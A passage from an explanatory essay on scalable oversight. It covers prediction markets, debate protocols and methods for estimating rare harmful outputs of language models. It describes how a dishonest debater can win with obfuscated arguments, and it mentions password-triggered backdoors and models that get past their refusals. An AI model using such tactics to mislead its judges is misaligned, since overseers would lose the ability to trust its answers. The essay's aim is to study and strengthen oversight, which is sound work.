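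Hubinger proposes letting a debating AI point out what its opponent would have said in answer to a different question, which would expose the conflict between the two policies. Hubinger adds that this would bring debate closer to market making, a scheme in which one AI predicts what a person will end up believing and another shows the person information that could change that belief. If the predictions were inconsistent in a way that showed only when someone combined thousands of them, there might be no short way to show this to a person, and market making could not then correct it. Hubinger notes that market making therefore relies on something very similar to the n-way assumption.

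### How coherent are people?

People can struggle to judge the probability of even two things being true together. In 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a fictional woman named Linda, who had studied philosophy and cared about social justice. They asked students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy.

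One explanation, which Fintan Costello and Paul Watts developed in 2014, is that people reason roughly correctly from noisy samples. They recall some examples, count how many fit the description, and occasionally miscount one. If they miscount each example with probability d, their average estimate of a probability p is

(1 − 2d)p + d.

With d = 10%, a true probability of 5% becomes 14% on average, and one of 4% becomes 13.2%. The averages are in the right order, but a person who recalls only a few examples will often reverse them. Equal noise in both estimates should reverse the order no more than about half the time, so it doesn't fully explain a rate of 85%. People might miscount more often when they have to check two conditions. With d = 15% for the conjunction, its average estimate rises to 17.8%, above the 14% for the single event. Some people may also take "bank teller" to mean a bank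 teller who isn't a feminist.

Averaging many people's answers removes the random part of this error but not the pull towards 50%. With d = 1%, people would on average rate a 99% statement at 98.02%. Multiplying a thousand such estimates gives about 0.000000002 instead of 0.00004, 20,000 times too low even if the statements are independent. An overseer who knew d could reverse the formula, but an error in d would have a similarly large effect.

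### Markets that keep a joint distribution

In a combinatorial prediction market, people judge small groups of events, and a computer keeps a joint distribution that is always coherent. In any prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents corresponds to a probability of 30%. A combinatorial market also accepts bets on combinations of events and on conditional probabilities.

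Most such markets use a rule by the economist Robin Hanson, in which an automated market maker accepts every bet. A trader who changes the probability of an event from p to x receives b · ln(x/p) if the event happens and b · ln((1 − x)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't, where b sets the size of the stakes. With b = $100, raising a probability from 10% to 20% earns the trader $69 if the event happens and loses them $12 if it doesn't. Traders maximise their expected profit on a bet by moving the probability to the value they believe is correct. A bet on the probability of A given B has no effect on the probability of B, and nobody gains or loses from it if B doesn't happen. Someone who understands only the link between two events can therefore bet on that link alone.

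*Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (Chen, Fortnow and colleagues, 2008) proved that computing the prices is #P-hard even if every bet concerns only two events. In the proof, a trader takes a logical formula whose clauses each contain two events, and buys so many shares in each clause that the combinations satisfying the whole formula outweigh all the others. Anyone who could compute the prices could then work out how many solutions the formula has. *Efficiency of Constant Log Utility Market Makers* (2025) extends the hardness result to a class of other pricing rules.

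This result also applies to maximum entropy. Under Hanson's rule, a combination's probability is proportional to e^(s/b), where s is the number of shares that would pay out if it occurred. If every bet concerns one or two events, these probabilities have the same form as the maximum-entropy distribution for pairs, with the same enormous sum in the denominator. Computing probabilities from the maximum-entropy distribution is therefore #P-hard in general, even when all the weights are known.

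Two public prediction markets avoided the problem by assuming that each question depended directly on only a few others. DAGGRE, which opened in 2011 and covered world events, and its successor SciCast, which covered science and technology, were research projects funded by a US intelligence agency. Laskey, Sun and colleagues (2018) explain in *Graphical Model Market Maker for Combinatorial Prediction Markets* that both stored the joint distribution as a Bayesian network and updated it with the junction tree algorithm, which requires computation that grows exponentially with the network's treewidth. For 18 linked questions about ecology and Arctic ice, the full distribution would have needed over 200 billion probabilities, but the network needed only about 1,500. The methods easily supported live markets with 600 questions.

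To achieve this speed, the algorithm let traders bet freely only on events that it kept in the same group. In the final version of SciCast, traders could link other events, but the minimum bet rose with the extra computation. SciCast treated events without a link as conditionally independent by default, regardless of what traders believed.

Links are also hard to remove. To delete one, someone has to set the probabilities so that the two events it connects are exactly conditionally independent, and Laskey and colleagues note that traders have no obvious financial reason to do so. In a long-running market, links could therefore accumulate until the treewidth was too large to add more, although SciCast never had to delete any.

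### How well do the markets work?

There is some evidence that people can use combinatorial prediction markets. Hanson reports in *Combinatorial Prediction Markets* that laboratory experiments confirmed they were feasible and accurate for small sets of events. One such study, *An experimental test of combinatorial information markets* (2009), included groups of three people who forecast three related variables. Lahaie, Dudík and colleagues built a public market for the 2012 US elections, described in *A Combinatorial Prediction Market for the U.S. Elections*. It offered millions of possible predictions, and users created complex combinations.

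The DAGGRE team also tested whether a network could improve on a market's direct forecast. In *Improving Forecasting Accuracy Using Bayesian Network Decomposition in Prediction Markets*, Berea, Maxwell and Twardy (2012) examined whether Greece would leave the European Union by 1 June 2012. Their network split leaving into expulsion and voluntary withdrawal, and made expulsion depend on how Germany and the other members voted. They set the links, including a 90% chance that the others would follow Germany, and took the remaining estimates from the market.

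Greece stayed, and the network's Brier score was 0.00003, compared with 0.0025 for the market's direct forecast. Part of the difference arose because traders couldn't go below 1%. With the same limit, the network scored 0.00012, still 20 times better. But this was a single question whose answer was no, so any method that pushed the forecast towards zero would have improved the score. When the team repeated the question with a later deadline, the network and the traders disagreed. Berea and colleagues suggest that the model could be flawed, or that traders might have neglected the supporting questions or held incoherent beliefs.

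Low participation is another limit. DAGGRE had about 100 active questions and received about 80 forecasts a day from 20 users. A hundred questions form 4,950 pairs, so users would need about two months to consider each pair once. AI forecasters could supply many more judgements. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system whose results on ForecastBench, a standard forecasting test, were statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. However, even perfect probabilities for every pair would not determine the probability of the whole in the four-sided die example.

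Traders in a market also have little reason to study the dependence that matters most to an overseer. Suppose three safeguards all fail in one case in 1,000, and a trader knows that the chance of serious harm is then 20%, not the market's 10%. With b = $100, the trader would earn $4.44 on average by correcting the figure if the safeguards fail. In the other 999 cases the bet is void, so the expected profit is less than half a cent.

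## Can debate between AIs spare the judge the joint distribution?

An overseer who can't combine thousands of judgements could leave that work to AIs and settle only one point on which they disagree. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AIs defend opposing answers before a human judge. One AI splits its answer into simpler sub-claims, the other picks one to dispute, and they continue until they reach a claim the judge can check. A debate about whether a large change to a program is safe might come down to which version of a library the company uses. If every claim splits into ten and the debate lasts five rounds, the judge checks one of the 100,000 claims at the end of the full argument.

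The debaters often can't write out the whole argument. As *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, a calculation that is short for an AI may be far too long to write in a form people can judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that debate lets a judge with limited time settle any problem in PSPACE, but they assumed that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

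A debater with limited computing power may know that an argument is wrong without knowing where. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with prime numbers. Suppose x is the product of two secret primes, each hundreds of digits long. A standard test quickly shows that x isn't prime but doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them on an ordinary computer.

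A dishonest debater can claim that a composite number x is prime, divide the possible factors up to the square root of x into ten ranges that seem equally likely to contain a factor, and say that none of them does. One of these ten statements is false, but neither debater knows which, so the honest debater has to guess which range to challenge. If the dishonest debater splits the challenged range into ten again each round, the chance that the honest debater guesses correctly five times in a row is 1 in 100,000.

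This is an obfuscated argument, a problem Beth Barnes described in 2020 after it arose unplanned in debate experiments. The judge can't solve it by rejecting every long argument in which nobody finds a flaw, because that would also reject correct ones.

### Estimating instead of finding the flaw

Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask less of the second debater, which only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true. They call this debater the estimator and the one who defends an answer the prover. A debate runs as follows:

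1. The prover says whether the main claim is true, and the estimator gives the probability that it is.
2. The prover says whether that probability is too low, too high or about right. It then splits the claim into q sub-claims, with a rule that gives the answer to the claim from the answers to the sub-claims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for each sub-claim in turn, given the answers to the earlier ones. A trusted random draw picks answers with these probabilities, and the rule turns them into an answer to the main claim, 1 for true or 0 for false.
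4. If the prover said "too low", it gains that answer minus the estimator's probability for the main claim. If it said "too high", it gains the reverse. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.
5. The prover picks a sub-claim, and the debate continues with that as the main claim. In the last round, the judge's verdict replaces the random draw.

Suppose the estimator gives the main claim a 30% chance, but its probabilities for the sub-claims imply 80%. A prover who said "too low" gains, on average, 0.5 times the stake for that round. The judge doesn't have to check the estimator's answers for coherence, because the prover earns a reward for doing so.

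With this scoring, the prover gains nothing on average from obfuscation. Suppose one of ten sub-claims is false and the prover doesn't know which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks one at random, claims the 90% is too low and sends the sub-claim to the judge, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, for an average of zero.

The estimator still has to model the dependence between sub-claims correctly. If it treated the ten sub-claims as independent, the chance that all ten are true would be 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, which contradicts the 0% it gave the main claim. The prover could exploit that gap. To avoid it, the estimator has to state that exactly one sub-claim is false, which is a fact about their joint distribution. The protocol spares the judge the joint distribution, but the estimator needs one for each round's sub-claims. For q sub-claims,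 this distribution covers 2^q combinations, and the computation in the proof grows at least in proportion to 4^q. Since 4^q is about a million for ten sub-claims and 4 × 10⁵⁹ for 99, the prover has to keep each split small.

The estimator's probabilities can be wrong as long as the prover can't distinguish them from the truth. Any test the prover can run should give nearly the same average result on samples from them as on the true answers. This resembles calibrating forecasts for a fixed list of decisions, except that the prover's abilities determine the list.

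To prove that such an estimator exists, Brown-Cohen and colleagues start with equal probabilities for all combinations and adjust them whenever the prover could detect a difference from the truth. They show that a limited number of adjustments is enough. But each adjustment uses the true answers, so nobody can run the procedure on a question whose answer is unknown. Developers would have to hope that training produces such an estimator.

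### Stability and the 2026 correction

An honest prover can still lose if small changes in the probabilities of its sub-claims would overturn its conclusion. Suppose a claim is true only if 100 sub-claims are all true, and they are. An estimator can deny the claim by saying that exactly one sub-claim is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. This gives the main claim a probability of zero. But each sub-claim still gets a probability of 99%, only one percentage point from the truth, so the prover can point to only a small error in any of them.

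Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require stability. A split is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the marginal probabilities of the sub-claims can't change the probability of the main claim by more than ρε. In this example, ρ is 100.

The first version of the paper, from 2025, instead limited errors in the estimator's conditional probabilities. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found that this definition led to an error in the main theorem, and they became co-authors of the corrected version, dated July 2026.

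An example shows how much the definition matters. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it, and 66 do. To overturn the majority, 17 of the 66 would have to be wrong. Now let the estimator make errors of up to five percentage points:

- If the limit applies to conditional probabilities, the estimator can do no better than say that each of the 66 is wrong independently with probability 5%. The chance that 17 or more are wrong together is then about 2 in 100 million.
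- If the limit applies to marginal probabilities, the estimator can say that, with probability 19%, a random set of 17 papers is wrong together. Each paper is still wrong only 5% of the time, but the main claim loses 19 percentage points.

The estimator has in effect created a common-cause failure. Under the old definition, an argument could count as stable and still be open to this attack. The corrected definition covers every pattern of dependence between the estimator's errors.

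The corrected proof gives two guarantees for a debate of d rounds, with stakes that grow by a factor of ρ each round:

- Completeness: if the prover knows the right answer to every sub-claim and its splits are ρ-stable, an honest prover earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever the estimator does.
- Soundness: for every prover, there is an estimator that limits the prover's average earnings to 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions it answers correctly, plus a small amount η. The estimator's computing cost grows in proportion to 1/η².

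With ρ = 4 and five rounds, the honest prover earns at least 1/4,096. A prover that is wrong about half of all questions can earn at most half of that, plus η. The difference is detectable only if η is well below 1/4,096, which makes 1/η² more than 17 million.

Soundness doesn't depend on stability. The estimator can still beat a prover's unstable false argument, but an unstable true argument loses too, so the protocol stays safe but becomes less useful. Soundness also holds only on average over questions, so a false answer to a particular question may still win.

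### Sampling instead of estimating

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes the probabilities altogether. The prover splits the claim into sub-claims and says which are true. A challenger then works out how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in those answers. If it is too sensitive, the prover loses. Otherwise the challenger picks a sub-claim at random, the prover splits that one, and so on until the judge checks a single claim.

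In their example, an AI agent writes a social science paper and claims that a statistical assumption is justified. The judge would accept this if most of the correct papers in the field supported the assumption. Suppose there are 99 correct papers and the prover says that 66 of them support it. If there is no true majority, at most 49 do, so the prover must be lying about at least 17 of the 66. A challenger who checks one of the 66 at random finds a lie with probability at least 17/66, or about 1/4. If the prover says that only 50 papers support the assumption, a single lie is enough to create a false majority, and the challenger might have to check all 50 to find it.

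| Papers said to support the claim | Lies needed if the claim is false | Chance that one check finds a lie | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 4 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9 |
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |

The last column gives the fractional block sensitivity, ρ, which extends this reasoning to any rule for combining sub-claims. A sensitive block is a set of sub-claims whose answers, if all reversed, would change the conclusion. If each sub-claim gets a weight of zero or more, and the weights in every sensitive block must add up to at least 1, then ρ is the smallest possible sum of all the weights. With 66 supporting papers, a weight of 1/17 each is enough, for a total of 66/17, or about 3.9.

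The challenger can also use the weights to decide which sub-claim to check. If it picks each sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight, its chance of finding a lie is at least 1/ρ, because the lies behind a false conclusion always form a sensitive block. Suppose the claim also requires one laboratory report to be genuine. The report alone can overturn the conclusion, so it gets a weight of 1, and ρ rises to 4.9. The challenger then checks the report about 20% of the time, compared with 1% if it picked among the 100 documents with equal probability.

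This is the same ρ as in the corrected definition of stability, so both protocols handle the same class of arguments. But Li and colleagues offer a stronger guarantee. It covers each question separately, and honesty is the best strategy for either side whatever the other does. The challenger doesn't need to know which sub-claims are false or how likely they are.

If every split has a sensitivity of at most ρ, a debate of d rounds catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, that is 1 in 1,024, so about 4,700 debates would catch the false claim with 99% probability. With 99 sub-claims per split, exploring the full tree would mean checking 99⁵ final claims, or about 9.5 billion.

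When every step of an argument is necessary, ρ equals the number of sub-claims, so ρ^d is as large as the full tree and the method saves nothing. The obfuscated argument about prime numbers has this form, with ρ = 10. A challenger with a limit of 4 would reject it immediately, but would also reject a correct proof with ten necessary steps.

The calculation assumes the judge makes no mistakes. Suppose the judge gives the wrong verdict on 1% of final claims at random. An honest prover then loses 1% of debates, while a dishonest one might lose 1.1%, because only 1 in 1,024 debates reaches a lie. Telling the two apart with 95% confidence would take about 120,000 debates.

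### Could another protocol do better?

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can work with far fewer judgements. Suppose every split in an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, and a checker asks the judge m questions. Then some other set of possible judgements reverses the conclusion but changes the checker's chance of accepting it by at most m/ρ^d. To be right with 95% probability in both cases, the checker's chance of accepting must differ between them by at least 90 percentage points. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, the checker therefore needs at least 922 judgements (0.9 × 1,024, rounded up).

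The proof works by finding a good place to hide lies. No matter how the checker divides its attention among the sub-claims of a split, some sensitive block receives at most a 1/ρ share. Repeating this step inside each sub-claim of that block, level by level, gives a set of final claims that together receive at most a 1/ρ^d share. The result holds even if the checker can see the whole argument and has help from an honest challenger. The count of judgements includes any that the challenger looks up.

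The bound treats human judgement as a black box, so the checker can learn about it only by asking questions, and any pattern of answers is possible. The bound also requires the final claims to be different from one another. In practice, a judge who accepts one claim is more likely to accept a close paraphrase. An overseer who knew enough about how answers depend on each other could learn about many from one, and the bound would no longer apply. Li and colleagues conclude that a better protocol would have to relax the black-box assumption, but leave open how.

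### One AI instead of two

Debate assumes that the two AIs have similar abilities and that one of them has reason to be truthful. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) present a method that needs only one AI. It builds on interactive proofs, in which a verifier with little computing power questions a powerful but untrusted prover.

An earlier theorem by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan limits such proofs when a calculation relies on human judgements. If the result depends on every judgement being right, the verifier has to check every one. Chen and colleagues therefore consider robust calculations, whose result stays the same if up to a fraction ε of the judgements are wrong.

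In the simplest version, the AI uses a cryptographic hash to commit to all the questions and answers, so that it can't change them later. It then proves that the result follows from those answers, and the verifier checks a few at random. Suppose a review of a long contract involves 10,000 human judgements, and the verdict would stay the same despite up to 500 errors. If more than 500 answers are wrong, 59 random checks will find at least one of them at least 95% of the time. The number of checks depends on ε, the fraction of errors the verdict can tolerate (here 5%), so it would be the same for a million judgements with the same ε. This version protects only against provers that can't break the cryptography.

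Robustness is a stricter condition than low fractional block sensitivity. In the example with 66 papers and one laboratory report, a single error can reverse the conclusion, so the calculation isn't robust even though ρ is only 4.9. The method also needs a complete description of the calculation in advance, while debaters can split claims as they go.

Chen and colleagues have a second method for cases where a low-degree polynomial gives all the answers. The verifier then needs to check only one answer, because two different low-degree polynomials disagree at almost every point. A database can be put in this form, but there is no reason to think human judgement can.

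*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) allows for a human verifier who makes mistakes. In its example, an organiser checks a conference schedule for conflicts. If the schedule breaks one of 20 requirements, checking one at random misses the problem 95% of the time, so the organiser needs 59 checks to bring the chance of accepting the schedule below 5%. But if the organiser wrongly rejects a correct entry 1% of the time, and one rejection ends the review, a correct schedule passes all 59 checks only 55% of the time. Smaller checks help when they reduce mistakes enough to offset the larger number of checks.

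### Are real arguments stable?

No published experiment appears to measure how often real arguments are stable. The closest evidence is from 2020. According to Zhang and colleagues, William Saunders and co-workers showed each judge only one step of an argument and then combined the verdicts. This exposed some invalid arguments, but judgements of single steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. This result would be expected if small errors about steps often changed the conclusion, but the judgements of the steps may have been too poor for any rule to combine.

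Recent debate experiments measure other things, such as whether debate makes judges more accurate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) recorded judges' beliefs before each debate, to separate the effect of the debate from what they already knew. Debate helped human judges, but the results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 85% to 90%. The accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance.

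*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) used subjective questions and found that AIs were more persuasive when they defended what they already believed. When the debaters took turns, the judge favoured the one who spoke second. If speaking order can affect the verdict, the judge may err for reasons unrelated to the disputed claim.

A more direct test would be to reverse a few sub-claims in real arguments and record how often the conclusion changes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that scientists combining many studies already do something similar when they drop one study at a time and recalculate the result.

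Brown-Cohen and colleagues also suggest how to make an argument stable. If several independent pieces of evidence bear on each question the judge must answer, a majority vote among them can keep scattered errors from changing the answer. But asking the judge about each piece can't establish that the pieces are independent, so someone has to know how the evidence arose. Voting also does little for long chains when errors can cluster. If a claim requires ten steps, and a large body of unanimous evidence supports each, ρ is still about 20, because an error shared by half the evidence for any one step can overturn the claim.

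### Debating a probability

Stability is a weaker requirement than the n-way assumption, under which the probability of a large body of statements could be recovered from small groups. It requires only that an argument's conclusion not change much when its parts are slightly wrong. It also provides the kind of proven error bound that Irving wanted for learning the prior. Errors of ε at the bottom of a debate can change the probability at the top by at most ρ^d × ε. But with ρ = 4 and five rounds, this guarantees an error below ten percentage points at the top only if every probability at the bottom is within about 0.01 percentage points of the truth.

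In all of these protocols, each sub-claim is either true or false. An overseer can turn a statement about risk into a claim of this kind, such as "both safeguards fail in at most one case in 10,000". The prover might support it with two sub-claims, that the first safeguard fails in at most 1% of cases and that the second does too. Both sub-claims could be true and the main claim still false, because the safeguards might always fail together.

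For the argument to be valid, the second sub-claim must instead be that the second safeguard fails in at most 1% of the cases where the first has failed. The conclusion then follows by multiplication, and ρ is only 2. Debate can therefore help an overseer check a factorisation that an AI proposes, but someone has to notice whether it includes the dependence that matters.

Correlated evidence makes it hard to verify the rule for combining sub-claims, which Li and colleagues assume people can do easily. If ten favourable safety tests all rest on one mistaken theory, as in the case Bowkis and colleagues describe, every test report can still be true. The rule "the AI is safe if most tests were favourable" has a ρ of 2, so the argument passes the sensitivity check. Random checks find no lie because the error is in the rule for combining the reports.

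## How can the probability of a very rare failure be estimated?

A debate about risk often ends in a number that someone has to measure, such as "this safeguard misses at most one attack in 10,000". Plain testing is enough when failures are common. If a system fails once in a million runs, the overseer needs either millions of tests or a method that gets more information from each test. All such methods rely on assumptions about how failures arise.

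### What clean runs can show

Suppose a system fails in each run with probability p, independently of the other runs. The chance of N runs without a failure is (1 − p)^N, which is close to e^(−pN) when p is small. This chance is 5% when pN = ln 20, or about 3. An overseer who sees no failure in N runs can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/N, because a higher rate would produce no failures less than 5% of the time. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million runs without a failure. If one run fails, the overseer needs about 4.7 million runs in total.

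At ten minutes a run, three million runs take 57 years on one machine, or three weeks on 1,000 machines. The number of runs required also grows with the size of the planned deployment. To show that the chance of any failure in n future runs is below δ, the overseer has to show that the failure rate per run is below about δ/n, which takes about 3n/δ test runs without a failure. For δ = 1%, the test needs about 300 times as many runs as the deployment.

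Engineers faced this limit long before language models existed. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a system that fails with probability one in a billion during a ten-hour mission. A single copy would run for over a million years, on average, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait for the first failure would be 114 years.

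They also tried extrapolating from how failure rates fall as programmers fix bugs. One program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the standard after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) concluded that combining such evidence with models of a system's structure and signs of good engineering practice would support stronger claims, but still not claims as strong as the standard requires.

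Overseers of AI can sometimes test a system faster than it runs in practice. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing would take 1.3 years instead of the million years. Popular language models receive billions of requests a day, so even a failure rate of one in a billion would produce failures daily.

### Importance sampling

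Importance sampling uses a modified version of the system that fails often, then corrects for the modification. Let p(x) be the probability that the original model gives output x, and q(x) the probability that the modified model does. Let h(x) be 1 if the output is harmful and 0 if it isn't. Then

P(harm) = the average of h(x) · p(x)/q(x) over outputs x from the modified model.

The ratio p(x)/q(x) is the output's weight. The formula is exact as long as the modified model can produce every harmful output that the original can.

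Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request 99.99% of the time. Otherwise it begins with "Sure", and half of those answers are harmful, so the true risk is 0.005%. The overseer builds a modified model that begins with "Sure" half the time and then continues exactly as the original would:

1. Draw 1,000 answers from the modified model. About 500 begin with "Sure", and about 250 are harmful.
2. Give each harmful answer a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002.
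3. Add the weights and divide by the number of answers. The estimate is 250 × 0.0002/1,000 = 0.00005, or 0.005%.

The standard error is about 5.5% of the estimate. Plain sampling would need about 6.7 million answers to be as precise.

The method goes wrong if the original model fails in some way that the modified model rarely does. Suppose the original also tells a harmful story once in 10,000 answers, while the modified model does so once in a million. The true risk is then 0.015%. But 999 times out of 1,000, the sample contains no such story, and the estimate stays near 0.005% with the same small standard error. In the remaining case, a single story with a weight of 100 raises the estimate to 10%. The estimates are right on average, but an overseer with only one estimate cannot tell that it is too low.

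### Importance sampling on language models

Wu and Hilton (2024) first posed this problem formally for language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They asked how often a random input makes a model rank a particular token as the most likely next token. Their models were tiny by current standards, with one, two or four layers, and the inputs were random strings of eight kinds, such as hexadecimal characters or Spanish words. They ran 4.3 billion inputs of each kind through each model to find how often each token actually ranked first, then chose tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 runs.

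Wu and Hilton tried two forms of importance sampling, both of which favour input tokens that make the target token more likely. An independent version adjusts each position in the input separately. A random-walk version changes one token at a time while taking the rest of the input into account, so it can find tokens that matter only in combination. The independent version was more accurate on the one-layer model and the random walk on the four-layer model, which they attribute to larger models having more complex interactions between tokens. On their scoring rule, the random walk's average error on the four-layer model was as bad as making every estimate 11 times too high, compared with 36 times too high for giving the same answer for every token, which is about all plain sampling allows on this budget.

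Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied importance sampling to whole answers from five open-weight models. The 313 harmful requests they used contained no tricks to get around the models' safeguards. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When 10,000 answers to each request were randomly sampled from the model, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

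Angell and colleagues built the modified models by weakening a direction in each network's internal activity that is associated with refusing. To keep the importance weights from varying too much, they could also blend the modified model with the original, or switch back to the original after the first few tokens. The estimates mostly matched those from plain sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers. For risks of around one in 10,000, 500 answers were enough, whereas 500 plain samples would contain no harmful answer 95% of the time.

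The comparison left out requests for which 10,000 plain samples contained no harmful answer. By the 3/N rule, such a result shows only that the risk is below about 0.03%, so it can't confirm the smallest estimates, such as five in a trillion for one request to the model Phi-4. The method also needs access to the model's weights, which outside overseers often lack.

### Working with activations

Importance sampling can't give a useful estimate if the search never finds a failure. Wu and Hilton also tried a method that doesn't need to find one. Just before choosing a token, their models represent the input as a list of 512 numbers, called an activation. The method works as follows:

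1. Collect activations from n ordinary runs.
2. Split each activation into a part along one direction that favours the target token, and a remainder. Rescale the activations so that the two parts are uncorrelated.
3. Treat the parts as independent, and pair every part from step 2 with every remainder. This gives n² artificial activations, or 4.3 billion from 65,536 runs.
4. Count the share of these that would produce the target token.

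Uncorrelated quantities can still be dependent. If the model produces the token only when both parts are extreme, and each is extreme in one run in 1,000, the pairing method estimates a probability of one in a million. The true probability could be anywhere from zero to one in 1,000, depending on how often the extremes coincide. On the four-layer model, the method's average error was as large as if every estimate were 23 times too high. Extra runs reduced the error only up to a point, and the method remained worse than importance sampling. Wu and Hilton attribute this to the independence assumption.

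Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, instead use multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. Let s be the target token's lead over its closest rival, so that the model chooses the target when s reaches 0. For rising levels L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K = 0,

P(s ≥ 0) = P(s ≥ L₁) · P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) · … · P(s ≥ L_K | s ≥ L_(K−1)).

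The method starts with 2,000 activations and sets the first level so that about 40% of them exceed it. It replaces the rest with copies of those that do, moves all the activations by small random steps without letting any fall back below the level, and then repeats the process with a higher level. Multiplying together the shares that exceeded each level gives the probability. Since 0.4²³ is less than one in a billion, 23 rounds are enough for the rarest tokens.

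The product is valid however the levels depend on each other, because each factor is conditional on the level before it. But the method works only if the score rises gradually as a failure gets closer. If a model misbehaves only when its input contains a secret password, a nearly correct password scores no higher than a random one, so splitting cannot move towards the correct one.

The random steps also have to follow a model of which activations are plausible, and this model again requires an assumption about dependence. Parulekar and Liu treat the rescaled coordinates of the activation as independent. They tested variations of this model on 12 tokens with hexadecimal inputs. When each coordinate followed a bell curve, 11 of the 12 estimates were at least 1,000 times too low. Only one was that low when extreme values were more common, as in their standard version, and none were when the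 coordinates could be extreme together. The test was small, but it shows how much the estimate can depend on the assumed behaviour of rare activations.

Splitting is also slow. One estimate for the two-layer model took about seven minutes, compared with one or two minutes for importance sampling and about a second for the pairing method.

### Scoring very small probabilities

The ranking of these methods depends on how the overseer scores their errors. The table compares four scoring rules when the true probability is one in a million:

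| Scoring rule | Estimate ten times too low | Estimate ten times too high | Estimate of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 8 × 10^−13 | 8 × 10^−11 | 10^−12 |
| Squared error of the base-10 logarithm | 1 | 1 | Infinite |
| Itakura–Saito | 6.7 | 1.4 | Infinite |
| Shifted-power, α = 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 | Finite |

Squared error, the basis of the Brier score, is tiny for all three mistakes. It also penalises an estimate of zero less than an estimate ten times too high, so a monitor that always reported zero risk would get an excellent score.

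Scoring an estimate by the squared error of its logarithm solves the problem of scale but can reward dishonest answers. Suppose an overseer thinks the failure rate is equally likely to be one in 10,000 or one in 100 million. The chance that the next run fails is the average of the two, about one in 20,000. But the overseer minimises the expected squared error of the logarithm by reporting one in a million, which is 50 times too low. The scoring rule is therefore not proper, meaning that reporting one's actual probability doesn't always give the best expected score.

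Wu and Hilton use the Itakura–Saito rule, which is proper and depends only on the ratio between the true probability p and the estimate p̂:

loss = p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1.

When importance sampling finds no failure, it returns an estimate of zero, for which the loss is infinite. Wu and Hilton avoided this by adjusting each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which an overseer who needed the estimates wouldn't have.

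Parulekar and Liu's shifted-power rule removes the need for this adjustment. Its loss is the integral of (t − p)/(t + ε)^α from the true probability, t = p, to the estimate, t = p̂, multiplied by p^(α−2) so that rarer tokens don't count for less. A small ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero, and α sets how heavily underestimates are penalized relative to overestimates. At α = 1.5, an underestimate and an overestimate by the same factor have almost the same loss. At α = 2, the underestimate has the larger loss, and setting ε to 0 gives the Itakura–Saito rule.

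On the four-layer model, without any adjustment of the estimates, the average losses were:

| Method | α = 1.5 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Multilevel splitting | 28 | 4,547 |
| Pairing activation parts | 47 | 857 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 380 | 279,000 |
| Importance sampling, independent tokens | 707 | 538,000 |

Importance sampling ranked first in Wu and Hilton's comparison but last in this one, largely because it often estimated the probability as zero. The pairing method tends to overestimate, which is penalized only lightly at α = 2. Splitting is closer on average, but its estimates are sometimes far too low. An overseer deciding whether to release a model might reasonably prefer the pairing method, since a false alarm usually does less harm than a false assurance of safety.

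Even the reference values are uncertain. A token with a probability of one in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its measured frequency has a relative standard error of about 48%. When Parulekar and Liu dropped tokens that appeared fewer than 20 times, splitting no longer beat the pairing method on every model at α = 1.5.

### Forecasting a larger deployment

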